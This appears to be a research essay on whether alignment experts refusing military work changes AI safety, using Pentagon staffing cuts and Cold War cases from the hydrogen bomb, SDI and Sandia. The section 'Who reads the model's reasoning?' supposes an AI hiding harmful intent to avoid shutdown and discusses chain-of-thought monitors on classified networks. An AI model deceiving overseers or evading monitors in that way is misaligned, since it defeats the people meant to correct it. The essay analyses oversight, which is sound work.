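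According to a letter from two Democratic members of Congress (Office of Senator Warren, 2026), the department had given no analysis to justify the reorganisation as of May 2026. An earlier letter from the Office of Senator Warren cites press reports that the cuts were retaliation for DOT&E's decision to oversee the planned Golden Dome missile defence system, which would mean the testers lost their posts for doing their jobs.

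Military safety engineering remains stronger in some fields. DOT&E's cyber group has regained nearly all its posts, and its space group most of them. Aircraft carriers are still a standard example of dangerous work that skilled crews manage well. Nuclear weapons are a less certain case, since Newhouse (2026), in *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions*, reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration has lost more staff than it had recently gained.

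### The Pentagon's AI office

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads the department's adoption of AI. Its February 2025 organisation chart included a Responsible AI unit and a deputy chief for "acquisition and assurance" (CDAO, 2025). Assurance here means gathering evidence that a system works and can be trusted.

By that spring, so many leaders and technical staff were leaving that one official called the office "clearly in crisis", according to DefenseScoop's *CDAO’s future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart*. The acting deputy for acquisition and assurance was among those who left. The official said people were leaving through the administration's workforce reductions "or simply by choice", which could include objections of conscience. The department replied that many of the changes were improvements that matched staff to the office's functions.

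CDAO then abolished its chief technology officer's directorate, which had received more than $340 million in fiscal 2024. An official told DefenseScoop that the effect was minimal because every other directorate had its own strong technical staff (*Pentagon's AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of 'efficiencies'*).

In August 2025 CDAO also stopped reporting directly to the deputy secretary of defence and moved under Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion". Andrew Mapes, CDAO's second-in-command, says in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move has made AI more prominent and let the office work faster. Both could be true, since an office can deliver tools faster while losing some of its power to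 withhold them.

The Pentagon still does AI safety work. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a review from October 2026, describes a Responsible AI Division whose job includes testing and monitoring. But *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Responsible AI team had filled only three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026. The department counted 378 uses of AI that month, or 126 for each person on the team. Each service and agency is also supposed to have its own Responsible AI lead, so those three were not the only people responsible.

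The leads had trouble getting help from one another, though. A council meant to bring them together did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an account of GAO's findings. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Air Force staff said that during the gap they struggled to learn how other parts of the department handled the same problems.

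CDAO's *Leadership* web page lists no deputy for assurance or Responsible AI. David Jin used to run CDAO's AI assessment and assurance division, where he developed the department's approach to evaluating large language models. He then led the rollout of GenAI.mil, which gives military staff access to commercial chatbots, and is now an acting deputy chief. His expertise remains in the Pentagon and may well have made the rollout safer, but a head count of safety experts would not show moves like his from checking AI systems to deploying them.

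Filling the seven empty posts might not achieve what an alignment researcher would hope, because new recruits might spend some of their time removing limits they would rather keep. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy redefined Responsible AI to include using models without usage terms that could limit lawful military applications. Officials told GAO that the division's task is to speed up adoption by building trust, and to streamline policy barriers.

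In early 2025 the Pentagon also moved to close two offices that specialised in preventing civilian harm: the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response office and the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which studied how to prevent civilian deaths and passed the lessons on to commanders. Congress had written the centre into law, so Hegseth could not simply abolish it, but the same legal status did not protect the staff of DOT&E.

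### Who reads the model's reasoning?

Turner's worry about classified networks would hold even without these cuts. He argues that an AI that wanted to cause harm would hide that intent to avoid being shut off, and that its chain of thought is one of the best places to detect it. The developer's staff normally cannot read the chain of thought on a classified network, and Turner expects that, by default, the military will have nobody trained to do it for them. A deceptive model there would be under weak oversight and close to powerful officials and infrastructure, so it could do serious damage with less ability than it would need elsewhere.

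The best evidence for this argument is that Anthropic cannot see even the risk scores from Claude Gov's monitor. Someone in the government could presumably read them, but they are useful only if somebody knows how to respond to a high score.

Turner predicts that the military will lack trained readers, and the evidence is mixed. Three people on a Responsible AI team of ten is a poor start. However, the assurance division that Jin led built tools for continuous monitoring, President Trump's June 2026 instruction called for systems that people can monitor, and OpenAI has promised researchers with security clearances. But monitoring can mean several things, and a tool that detects when a model's answers become less accurate may miss a model that answers well and deceives its users.

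The number of readers needed depends mainly on how good the automatic monitor is. GenAI.mil, which so far has mostly handled unclassified work, gives some idea of the volume. Its users had entered nearly 40 million prompts by the time it reached a million users in 2026, according to CDAO's *Organization*. Suppose a monitor sends one in 10,000 of those prompts to a human, who spends ten minutes on each. That makes 4,000 cases and about 670 hours of reading, which one person could finish in four months. A cruder monitor that flags one in 100 would create about 67,000 hours of reading, a year's work for more than 30 people.

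A few of the right people could therefore be enough if the monitor were good, and alignment researchers build good monitors. This is the strongest reason to think that a few refusals could matter a great deal. But if a civilian company lets the military use its monitor, an alignment researcher can build it there without ever working on a classified network.

### Is civilian AI any better off?

Military AI could be short of safety expertise even if other fields have as little or less. A hospital that buys Claude probably employs no alignment researchers either. But it uses the commercial version, with live safeguards and Anthropic's staff available, so it benefits from their skill without hiring them. A military user on a classified network gets much less of that benefit.

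A civilian business can also download a model and run it on its own computers, where the developer can't see what it does and nobody has to test it before use. Some of the least supervised AI systems are probably in ordinary companies.

The military may still be ahead on independent testing. By law, a major weapon cannot go into full production without DOT&E's approval, while an American company can generally release a chatbot without outside approval. This advantage is smaller than it looks, because DOT&E's list covers weapon programmes, and a chatbot that the department buys as ordinary software may never appear on it. Missile programmes also routinely employ system safety engineers, who are much rarer at software companies.

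Military AI most plausibly has the least expertise in detecting deception in models on classified networks. It is doubtful that it has the least in testing and system safety. Even equal staffing would not mean that military AI was as safe as commercial AI, because a chatbot's error is more likely to kill someone in a targeting tool than in a sales email.

### Orders, pay, clearances and conscience

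Most of the counted losses resulted from orders from above. DOT&E had 20 vacancies before Hegseth's order. Even if conscientious refusal caused all of those and the seven in the Responsible AI team, it would account for 27 posts, compared with the 96 that Hegseth removed from DOT&E alone. The real number due to refusal is surely far lower, because offices have vacancies for many ordinary reasons and most weapons testers chose defence work long ago.

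The cuts went well beyond safety staff. *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* (Noury, 2026) reports that the department eliminated roughly 78,000 civilian posts in 2025, about 10% of the total, and did not assess the effects. Of the 48 weapon programmes that GAO asked about staffing, 37 said they had lost people, according to MeriTalk. Refusal to work on AI could hardly have caused losses on that scale, or the similar losses at the nuclear agency.

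The effect of pay is harder to measure. Michael said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon AI chief departing to work on Golden Dome effort* (2025) that rebuilding CDAO was "really hard" because people skilled in AI can make so much money in private industry. He thought good engineers had left earlier because the office was not turning its work into usable tools. He took charge after many of them had gone, so he had some incentive to blame earlier management. But he did not mention conscience, and his remedy was to persuade recruits that the mission was important, which would be unlikely to win over people who objected to it.

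Security clearance rules keep many AI researchers out of classified work, whether or not they object to it. Clearances normally go only to US citizens, after a background check that can take months. Many AI researchers working in the United States are foreign, so some of those who refuse classified work could not have done it anyway.

| Cause | Size, where figures exist | Expertise it probably affects most |
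| --- | --- | --- |
| Orders from above | 96 of DOT&E's 126 civilian posts, with 15 later restored | Independent testing, civilian protection |
| Pay and other hiring trouble | 33 of 48 weapon programmes report difficulty hiring or keeping staff | AI specialists of all kinds |
| Clearance and citizenship rules | Not measured | Alignment research |
| Isolation from the developer | Anthropic sees none of Claude's classified use | Monitoring for deception |
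| Conscientious refusal | At most 27 vacancies in the two offices, probably far fewer | Alignment research |

If the Pentagon never creates a post for someone to read models' reasoning, an alignment researcher's refusal to do that work would not show up in these vacancy figures. The figures also miss refusals by companies. When the military stopped using Claude, it lost whatever Anthropic's safety staff had contributed, although the department could have kept that help by accepting Anthropic's two limits.

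An invented example shows how the causes combine. Suppose 100 alignment researchers have the skills to monitor a model on a classified network, but only the 50 who are US citizens are eligible. Half of those refuse on grounds of conscience, and four-fifths of the remaining 25 won't work for government pay, which leaves 5 candidates. If the Pentagon has 3 posts, it can fill them all. Persuading every objector would give it 10 candidates, but it would still hire only 3.

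If the Pentagon created 20 posts for monitors instead of 3, 15 would stay empty at current pay. Persuading the objectors to join would fill 5 of those, while matching private pay would fill all 15 even if every objector still refused. At current pay, refusal would therefore leave the military with 5 fewer monitors, whereas with 3 posts it made no difference to the number.

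## What happened when weapons scientists refused

Scientists refused to work on three large American weapons programmes whose outcomes we now know: the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and SDI, President Reagan's missile defence plan. This history is a better guide than vacancy figures, which cannot show what would have happened if the objectors had taken the jobs. The three cases can help test whether objectors' places stay empty or go to less skilled people (claim 3), and whether refusing reduces danger more than the loss of skill increases it (claim 5).

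Most of these refusers were physicists who could have made the weapons work, not specialists in making them safe. Their refusals are fairly good evidence of how a lack of scarce talent affects a project, but weaker evidence of what happens when safety experts refuse.

### The atomic bomb

Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist who had done early research on the bomb in Britain. He joined the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico in 1944 because he thought the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. He was unhappy there, but he stayed as long as he thought the Germans might find a shortcut. Late that year he learned that they had abandoned their project. He decided his presence was "no longer justified" and returned to England, as he recalls in *Joseph Rotblat*, an account of his life. He was the only scientist to leave for moral reasons, according to the National Museum of Nuclear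 Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*.

His departure had no visible effect on the bomb. The project employed thousands of scientists and engineers and tested its first weapon in July 1945, about seven months after he left. He also couldn't use his exit to persuade anyone at the time, because US officials, who nearly stopped him from going, told him not to discuss his reasons, according to Digital Commonwealth, an online archive. He published an essay about leaving in 1985 and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995 for his campaigning. Leaving may have given him more authority as a campaigner, but several physicists who stayed to the end also spoke out against nuclear weapons later.

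Lise Meitner, an Austrian physicist, helped discover and explain nuclear fission, the reaction that powers an atomic bomb. When she was invited to join British scientists at Los Alamos, she replied, "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!" The invitation came in 1943 according to Today in Science History's *Lise Meitner Quotes*, or in 1942 according to the National Park Service's *Women of the Manhattan Project*.

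Few people understood fission better than Meitner, but the project could manage without her because she had published her explanation in 1939 with her nephew, Otto Frisch, and Frisch went to Los Alamos. An expert can withhold only the work she has not yet published. Wiener had the same difficulty with his missile paper.

Two refusals are too few to show what a large boycott would have done. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) recounts that virtually no scientist challenged the development of the atomic bomb before Germany's defeat, and that few opposed using it on Japan even shortly before Hiroshima.

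### The hydrogen bomb loses its recruits

Opposition to the hydrogen bomb was much broader. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to start nuclear fusion, and physicists expected it to be about a thousand times more powerful than the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, the physicist Edward Teller and his allies urged the US government to build a hydrogen bomb as fast as possible.

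The government's atomic energy advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, met that October, and all eight members present opposed the plan. Six wanted the United States to renounce the bomb outright because it "might become a weapon of genocide". The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, would have renounced it only if the Soviet Union did the same. Rabi predicted during the meeting that the government would go ahead anyway, and said the only question was who would be willing to join in. President Truman approved the project in January 1950, in a seven-minute meeting.

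Teller had already started recruiting. In an interview for Web of Stories, he recalls going first to Fermi, who said he would not work on the bomb and hoped it would fail. In early 1950 Teller toured American universities and was shocked by the "icyness" of his younger colleagues. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, reported that Richard Feynman was "pretty definitely 'no'". Julian Schwinger of Harvard would not come either, but might if he was told it was appropriate by Harvard's president, James Conant, who had led the opposition among the government's advisers.

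Bradbury also complained that Oppenheimer was merely "neutral" about recruitment. A respected scientist could evidently keep several people from joining the project without asking anyone to refuse, because younger physicists looked to him for approval.

In March 1951 the physicist John Wheeler again asked Feynman to work on the hydrogen bomb. Wheeler put the chance of war by September at 40% or more. He told Feynman that Feynman would make a bigger percentage difference to the bomb than to anything else in the national effort. Wheeler was arguing from replaceability decades before MacAskill wrote about it, but Feynman still declined.

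Conscience was only one reason people stayed away. Fitzpatrick (1999), in *Fission before Fusion and the Rarity of Atoms*, reports that many of the younger physicists Teller approached wanted nothing to do with secrecy, loyalty checks, the FBI or politicians. Some worried about the morality of the bomb. Los Alamos also had too few houses, and universities were reluctant to release their best people. John Manley, one of the laboratory's leaders, thought many good scientists felt a "moral repugnance" towards weapons of mass destruction but would build them if they thought national defence required it. Nobody seems to have counted how many refused for each reason, so we cannot attribute the whole shortage to conscience.

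### Why Hans Bethe refused and then joined

Hans Bethe had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, and Teller badly wanted him back. Bethe seriously considered returning in October 1949. Then he had a long talk with the physicist Victor Weisskopf about what a war with hydrogen bombs would be like. They agreed that even if their side won, the world afterwards would not be the one they wanted to preserve. In February 1950 Bethe wrote to Bradbury that developing the bomb was "morally wrong and unwise for our national security". He said he would take no part in discussions of it, though a war might change his mind.

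The Korean War began in June, and that summer Bethe started to consult on the hydrogen bomb. He hoped to prove that nobody could make one, as he explains in *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb*. A proof would have applied to the Soviet Union too, so both countries would have been safer. He gave up this hope in the spring of 1951, when Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that looked likely to work. Bethe then helped to build the bomb, because he thought a country in a race had to try to win it. In 1954 he still called the bomb a "calamity" and thought the United States should first have tried for an agreement with the Soviet Union.

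Bethe's moral view of the bomb seems to have changed less than his view of the facts. He had always thought the danger of a Soviet hydrogen bomb was the one good argument for an American one, and that argument became much stronger once he knew such a bomb could work. A scientist who thought helping to build the bomb was wrong regardless of what the Soviet Union did would have had no reason to follow him.

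Other opponents also returned. Fermi was doing calculations at Los Alamos by the summer of 1950, and Rabi later consulted for a group at Princeton. Scientists who boycott a weapons project have little bargaining power if they will join as soon as the enemy might be ahead, because a government that expects this can wait. But joining at that point made sense for people who had mainly wanted to prevent an arms race.

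### Who took the empty places

Los Alamos hired mostly new PhDs and lengthened its working week from 40 hours to 48. Teller and Wheeler complained in the summer of 1950 that the number of theoretical physicists had fallen. But Bradbury's figures, which Bethe cites, show the theoretical division growing from 22 scientists to 35 over that year. Both accounts may be right, because many of the recruits were due to arrive that summer.

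Teller cared more about quality. He thought a dozen good people could be worth as much as the rest of the 400 the laboratory planned to hire. Bradbury said he could certainly "use a Bethe or two" but that "they don't come by the dozen", so hiring beginners was the practical choice. This fits claim 3, because the project filled its posts, but with less experienced people. Some of the hires would presumably have been inexperienced even if nobody had refused, since there were never many physicists like Bethe.

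In 1951 Wheeler set up a group at Princeton. He wrote that since the scientists would not come to the work, he would "take the work to the men". Bradbury opposed the plan because he feared it would weaken Los Alamos further.

A project can lose its critics even if none of them refuses to serve. William Borden, an aide to the senator who chaired Congress's atomic energy committee, urged that supporters of the bomb fill vacancies at the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of the bomb. In 1952, after several scientists had written to Truman against Oppenheimer, the president did not reappoint him, Conant or a third opponent, Lee DuBridge, as advisers.

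### Did the refusals delay the bomb?

The main problem in 1950 was that Teller's design did not work. Ulam and a colleague checked the calculations by hand and found that the bomb would need an enormous amount of tritium, a rare and expensive form of hydrogen. Further work by Ulam and Fermi suggested that the fusion reaction would die out even if it started.

Bethe listed four things the hydrogen bomb required: a workable idea, enough competent people, efficient atomic bombs to set it off, and fast computers. By his account, good enough atomic bombs became available only in 1950 or 1951, and computers fast enough for the full calculations came later. Additional physicists in the late 1940s would have worked on the same flawed design, and he saw no reason to think they would have found the better one sooner. Los Alamos tested a device only about 20 months after Ulam and Teller published the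 first part of their new idea within the laboratory in March 1951.

Bethe was not neutral. He wrote his account in 1954, partly out of anger at a book that accused Los Alamos and Oppenheimer of delaying the bomb. Teller thought in August 1952 that progress was still too slow. If Feynman and Schwinger had come in early 1950, they might have exposed the old design's flaws some months earlier, or even thought of the new one. But the two people who did think of the new design had never refused, and Fitzpatrick notes that Teller had earlier dismissed one of its main ingredients as unimportant. Teller's enthusiasm for the old design may have delayed the bomb more than the refusals did.

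The Los Alamos project needed someone careful and independent to find its errors, but that person did not have to be a conscientious objector. When Bethe visited around April 1950 to defend the advisers' opposition to the bomb, he met "almost universal hostility". Staff were then working at high speed on a programme whose central calculations were wrong. Their excitement could suggest that a project without objectors loses its judgement, but Ulam, who exposed the errors, had no moral objection to the bomb. He thought it could not be immoral to calculate how nature behaves, and that scientists would handle such weapons more safely than "demagogues or jingoists".

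Ulam's corrections concerned whether the bomb would explode as intended, not whether it might explode by accident. The history of these refusals therefore gives little reason to think that they made hydrogen bombs more or less prone to accidents.

### The argument about the hydrogen bomb

The objectors also tried to persuade the public, but secrecy made this harder. After Truman's decision, the Atomic Energy Commission barred its staff and consultants from discussing even unclassified facts about the hydrogen bomb. In February 1950, twelve prominent physicists, including Bethe, still asked the government to promise never to use the bomb first. Bethe, Oppenheimer and Albert Einstein appeared on Eleanor Roosevelt's television programme to explain the danger.

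The share of Americans who wanted the government to try for an agreement with the Soviet Union before going ahead rose from about half at the end of January to 68% in March. Galison and Bernstein do not establish that the physicists caused this rise. The change in opinion did not restrain Truman, who secretly ordered preparations for mass production on 10 March.

One reason for the order was the arrest of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos and spied for the Soviet Union. Officials feared he had given away the secret of the hydrogen bomb. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) argues that he could have passed on only mistaken assumptions and unfinished calculations. Oppenheimer had said much the same in February 1950, but most of the evidence was secret, so outsiders could not easily tell who was right.

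A complete American boycott would probably not have kept the Soviet Union from trying to build a hydrogen bomb. According to an editor's note in a later version of Bethe's essay, the Soviet programme began in 1949 or earlier. But Bethe preferred an agreement between the two countries. He thought it could have worked without inspectors, because neither side would trust a hydrogen bomb it had not tested, and the other side would detect a test. The United States never proposed such an agreement, so we don't know whether the Soviet Union would have accepted it or kept to it.

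### The pledge against Star Wars

SDI provoked the largest organised refusal of the three. In 1985, physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois started the pledge to refuse SDI money. The table draws on The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985), Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*, and a newspaper report quoted alongside UC Berkeley CS Division's *Statement on Star Wars* (1985).

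| Date | Reach of the pledge | Support in physics departments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 1985 | More than 40 campuses | Majority of the faculty at 12 universities |
| May 1986 | 3,700 faculty and 2,800 graduate students | Majority in 59 research departments |
| October 1986 | Nearly 7,000 people | Nearly 60% of all faculty in 20 leading departments |

Support varied a good deal, even among leading departments. *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* reported that 42 of 56 physicists at Princeton signed. So did 53 of 73 at Illinois, but only a third at Harvard.

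Engineers were more willing to take part. The head of electrical engineering at Cornell told Physics Today that between a fifth and a quarter of his faculty had shown some interest in SDI contracts. Those most likely to accept worked on microwaves, electronic devices and particle beams, all useful for missile defence. The pledge was therefore weaker in some of the fields where a shortage of researchers might have hurt the programme.

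SDI's science office had begun recruiting university researchers in the spring of 1985 and quickly received about 3,000 inquiries. It called the academic response "immediate and overwhelming", a boast that helped provoke the pledge. Neither the number of inquiries nor the number of signers measures how much labour SDI gained or lost, because inquiring was not a commitment and not every signer would otherwise have applied.

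Lieutenant Colonel Simon Worden, an assistant to the head of SDI, said that only a small percentage of people in technical and engineering fields had signed, and that very little SDI research was basic. He had an obvious interest in playing down the boycott. But if he was right about the research, university physicists could withhold only a small part of what the programme needed.

People in industrial and government laboratories could have withheld more. About a dozen scientists, some at such laboratories, circulated a separate letter asking Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research, but it did not ask anyone to refuse the work. Laboratory staff often had little say over who paid for their projects, so for some, a pledge would have meant promising to resign.

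The boycott did not visibly deprive the programme of researchers. In 1986, while scientists were still signing the pledge, SDI and the rest of the Pentagon were funding a growing share of American physics research. Some of the money may have gone to weaker researchers than it would have without the pledge, but these figures cannot show whether it did. They also cannot show whether SDI became less safe, since the shield never went into service.

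### What the public criticism achieved

The signers could have turned down the money quietly, as APS points out, and even that might have had some political effect. The physicist Vera Kistiakowsky complained that SDI officials treated participation in the research as support for the programme. Those officials could have counted a scientist who accepted a contract as a supporter, even one who criticised SDI.

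Critics also risked losing other military money. Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, told senators in 1985 that he was not keen to fund even basic research by people who spoke out against the department's aims. Had the Pentagon denied them funding, it would have lost critics who were still willing to work for it, as well as those who had refused.

Physicists as a group were sceptical of SDI, but less hostile to research on it than the pledge's signers were. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, commissioned a random telephone survey of 549 members of the American Physical Society. In it, 54% thought the programme was a step in the wrong direction and 29% disagreed. Respondents opposed deployment by 62% to 23%, but 77% favoured basic laboratory research on SDI, so many must have opposed deployment while supporting the kind of work that the signers refused to do. Opposition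 was strongest among those who said they knew most about SDI.

The public was harder to convince. In January 1985, 62% of Americans thought such a system could work. Parnas then resigned and the pledge spread to dozens of campuses, but in November 58% still thought so. The four-point fall could reflect the scientists' arguments, but it is also small enough to be chance.

Parnas and other computer scientists made officials defend the software in public, which they might otherwise have avoided. SDI's stated aim had been to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". By 1986 Worden was calling it a "misconception" that the goal was a perfect defence, and saying that the goal was a better way to deter war. Criticism of the software and the physics may have pushed officials towards this more modest aim, or they may have held it privately from the start.

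Some of the most damaging criticism of SDI was unrelated to the boycott. A panel of the American Physical Society studied lasers and particle beams and concluded that there had been too little progress to judge whether they could ever work in a missile defence. The Scientist's *Physicists Question SDI Weapons* reported that the findings cast doubt on plans to move quickly towards deploying a simple version of SDI. SDI's supporters questioned whether the panel had read its subject too broadly, but they could not dismiss its report as just a petition.

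The Pentagon ended SDI in 1993 without building the shield Reagan had described. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, which removed the main reason for the programme. SDI might have gone further if the Cold War had lasted, or its cost and technical problems might have stopped it anyway, so its end does not show how much the critics achieved.

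## What happened when worried experts stayed in weapons programmes

Claim 4, that the missing skill would have changed outcomes, is easier to test by looking at a safety specialist who stayed. Bob Peurifoy was an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. From 1973 he tried to make the weapons less likely to go off by accident. New weapons had better safety devices within a few years, but one of the older weapons that worried him stayed on bombers until 1990.

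### How a fire could set off a bomb

A typical nuclear weapon has a plutonium core inside a shell of high explosive. To cause a nuclear explosion, detonators have to set off the shell at several points at once, so that it squeezes the core evenly. In a plane crash or a fire, stray electricity might reach the detonators and fire them as designed. Heat or impact might also set off the explosive at a single point, which should not cause a nuclear explosion but would scatter plutonium. A panel of physicists estimated in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) that such a blast could contaminate about 100 square kilometres.

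In 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. The physicist Sidney Drell, who chaired the 1990 panel, later wrote that a single switch had prevented a full nuclear explosion.

Sandia's engineers then learned how little they could rely on ordinary circuits. A team under Stan Spray burned, crushed and baked weapon parts. The journalist Eric Schlosser describes the results in *Command and Control* (2013), a history of nuclear weapon accidents. Charred insulation could conduct electricity and melted solder could reconnect a broken circuit, so nobody could predict where current would go in a burnt weapon.

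By 1972 Sandia had a design that did not depend on such predictions. Engineers put the parts that fire the detonators behind a barrier that blocks electricity, and covered its openings with two "strong links", switches that stay disconnected until they receive a particular signal. One needs a code from the operator, and the other needs motion like that of a real flight. The design also has a "weak link", a part such as a capacitor that the weapon needs to explode. It fails permanently at a temperature the strong links can survive, so a fire should disable the weapon before it destroys the switches. Sandia Lab News (2013) describes the aim as weapons that always work when needed and never work otherwise.

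In 1968 the Pentagon had set a limit of one in a million on the chance that an accident would cause a premature nuclear detonation. The panel thought a single strong link would fail to isolate the weapon in less than one in 1,000 accidents. If two strong links failed independently, both would fail in less than one in a million. But if damage to one made the other fail one time in ten, the chance of both failing would be one in 10,000, a hundred times the limit. The weak link is there partly because a very hot fire could destroy both strong links together.

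Another improvement, insensitive high explosive, mainly reduces the risk of scattering plutonium. Conventional explosive can detonate in an impact at about 100 miles an hour, while the insensitive kind requires an impact of at least 1,200 miles an hour. But insensitive explosive has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead using it has to be heavier or less powerful.

### Sandia's managers object first

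Peurifoy became a director of weapon development in September 1973 and reviewed the weapons already in service. William Stevens, who managed Sandia's nuclear safety department, writes in his internal history, *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001), that Peurifoy's first opponents were his own colleagues. In February 1974 Sandia's top managers heard a proposal to fit four older types of bomb with the new devices, and their reactions ranged from indifference to open opposition. Two vice presidents, Tom Cook and Al Narath, argued that a refit would imply that Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would replace the old ones anyway, and that the money would be better spent on research.

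Peurifoy and his boss, Glenn Fowler, then briefed a general who oversaw the weapons programme for the civilian agency that built the bombs. When he did nothing, they put their concerns in a letter, which Fowler signed in November 1974. It recommended that the government retire or refit seven types of weapon and replace four more over the next decade. Until then, Fowler wanted bombers to carry the riskier weapons on alert only for missions "absolutely required for national security reasons".

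Stevens says the response was mostly to delay by requesting further studies. When the general and a senior Pentagon official came to see Spray's burnt circuit boards, both became angry. Sandia kept showing the boards, and by 1990 about 5,000 people had seen the briefing, though many of them worked at Sandia.

Stevens was one of the campaigners, so he may be unfair to their opponents, who had some good reasons for caution. Schlosser recounts that a safety mechanism in a submarine warhead worked so badly in the 1960s that the Navy had to replace all the warheads. Refitting the two most widely used Air Force bombs would have cost an estimated $360 million. Cook and Narath were also partly right that new weapons would solve the problem, although this took much longer than Fowler wanted.

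In 1979 the Pentagon accepted the goal of a safer stockpile in principle. But it agreed to only two of the refits that the Department of Energy, by then in charge of building the weapons, had proposed on Sandia's advice. It wanted more study of ten other weapon systems and excluded 17. The government eventually refitted three of the 29 systems, about a tenth. That is well below the 30% at which Maya, the invented safety specialist, broke even. The comparison is rough, since preventing even one nuclear explosion could save far more lives than Maya would. Changes in deployment and the early retirement of some weapons also removed some of the danger.

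### Why new weapons changed faster

Peurifoy had much more success with weapons still in development. According to Schlosser, Peurifoy refused to sign Sandia's release for any new bomb or warhead that lacked the new safety devices, and no weapon could enter service without that signature. The first bomb with strong and weak links arrived in 1977. By 1990 slightly more than half of all American nuclear weapons had them.

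The same engineers, with the same evidence, could block an unsafe new weapon but could only complain about an old one. This is unusually good evidence that an insider's authority matters. The comparison is imperfect, because adding a switch to a new design costs less than recalling a thousand warheads from air bases. The military also objected less to devices that needed no changes to its aircraft and no money from its budget.

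Peurifoy did not succeed with every new weapon. In 1983 designers chose conventional explosive for the W88, a warhead for the Navy's Trident II missile, because insensitive explosive would have meant giving up about 10% of the missile's range, carrying seven warheads instead of eight, or making each warhead less powerful. The 1990 panel urged the government to reconsider, but the W88 stayed in service with conventional explosive.

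### What got the missile off the bombers

The older weapon that caused the most concern was SRAM-A, a short-range nuclear missile. The Air Force kept it on bombers on runways, ready to take off at short notice. In 1980 a B-52 carrying nuclear weapons caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons. Roger Batzel, the director of another weapons laboratory, told senators in 1988 that if the wind had blown the other way, the accident could have been worse than Chernobyl.

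That year the Department of Energy hired Gordon Moe, a former Sandia engineer and White House adviser, to lead a review of how it managed nuclear safety. Moe's panel warned that the potential for an accident would remain "unacceptably high" until the government resolved the issues. In one of his last acts as Sandia's president, Irwin Welber also signed a letter of concern, which nobody answered. He had softened the wording and sent it to a less senior official than his staff proposed, to keep good relations with the department.

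The breakthrough came partly by luck. Senator John Glenn, in New Mexico in April 1989 to campaign for a colleague, visited Sandia and heard Peurifoy's briefing. Glenn asked whether the new energy secretary, James Watkins, knew about the problem. Watkins did not, and Glenn was about to travel with him. Moe soon briefed Watkins, who raised the matter with the defence secretary, Dick Cheney.

Even then the Pentagon commissioned another study and left the missiles in place. In the spring of 1990 members of Congress questioned the laboratory directors about SRAM-A, and in late May the Washington Post reported that the Pentagon had decided to keep it on alert. On 8 June Cheney took it off the alert bombers. The Pentagon's study, finished in July, supported Sandia's concerns, and in December Cheney made the removal permanent for peacetime.

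The Drell panel's report did not prompt Cheney's permanent order, which came first. Congress had appointed the panel only in June. The panel mostly explained why the decision had taken so long. Its members worried that "serious issues" known for at least a decade had gone unattended. They noted that military officers dominated the committees that reviewed safety, and that a one-star admiral chaired the committee meant to bring safety problems to senior leaders. Some of its members were two-star officers who outranked him, and he could damage his career by pressing a point. The panel wanted the burden of proof to fall on those who said that a weapon was safe.

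Publicity probably made Cheney act in June, since fifteen years of private warnings had not been enough. But the same publicity might not have worked in 1975. By the time he acted, the Cold War was ending, so keeping the missiles on alert seemed less urgent. Faster computers had also let scientists model explosions in three dimensions, and the results showed that accidental detonation was a greater risk in some warheads than they had believed.

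The campaign was hard on some of those involved. Moe's employer did a lot of business with the military, and Stevens says Moe's persistence annoyed people there. Moe left the firm and took a master's degree in artificial intelligence before eventually returning.

### Did the changes prevent an accident?

Nobody can show that worried experts who stayed in weapons programmes made the weapons safer. Ray Kidder, a weapons physicist, told Congress that no American nuclear weapon had ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion, and he called this safety record "perfect" in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*.

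The US military counts 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons from 1950 to 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. This record is only weak evidence that the weapons were safe. If each accident had carried a 9% chance of a nuclear explosion, there would have been a 5% chance that none occurred. The record therefore rules out only risks far larger than the one-in-a-million limit the Pentagon had set. For the same reason, the lack of accidental nuclear explosions since 1980 cannot show that strong links prevented them.

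The improvement in the weapons themselves is clearer. The Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, accepts in *Nuclear Weapons Safety* that the remaining American weapons are fully protected against accidental nuclear explosion. It also says that much of the improvement came from retiring old weapons, which the end of the Cold War would have caused to some extent without Peurifoy.

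Peurifoy may have been replaceable. Spray's team had found the problem before he took charge of weapon development, and Fowler, Stevens and others campaigned with him. Moe and Spray later thought little would have happened without him, but they were his allies. Still, a less stubborn director with the same test results could have let the matter drop after the first meeting, as most of Sandia's management wanted.

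### The scientists who asked for a warning

Unlike Peurifoy, who wanted to change how weapons worked, some scientists who had helped build the atomic bomb tried in 1945 to change how the government would use it. They belonged to the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which worked on plutonium for the bomb.

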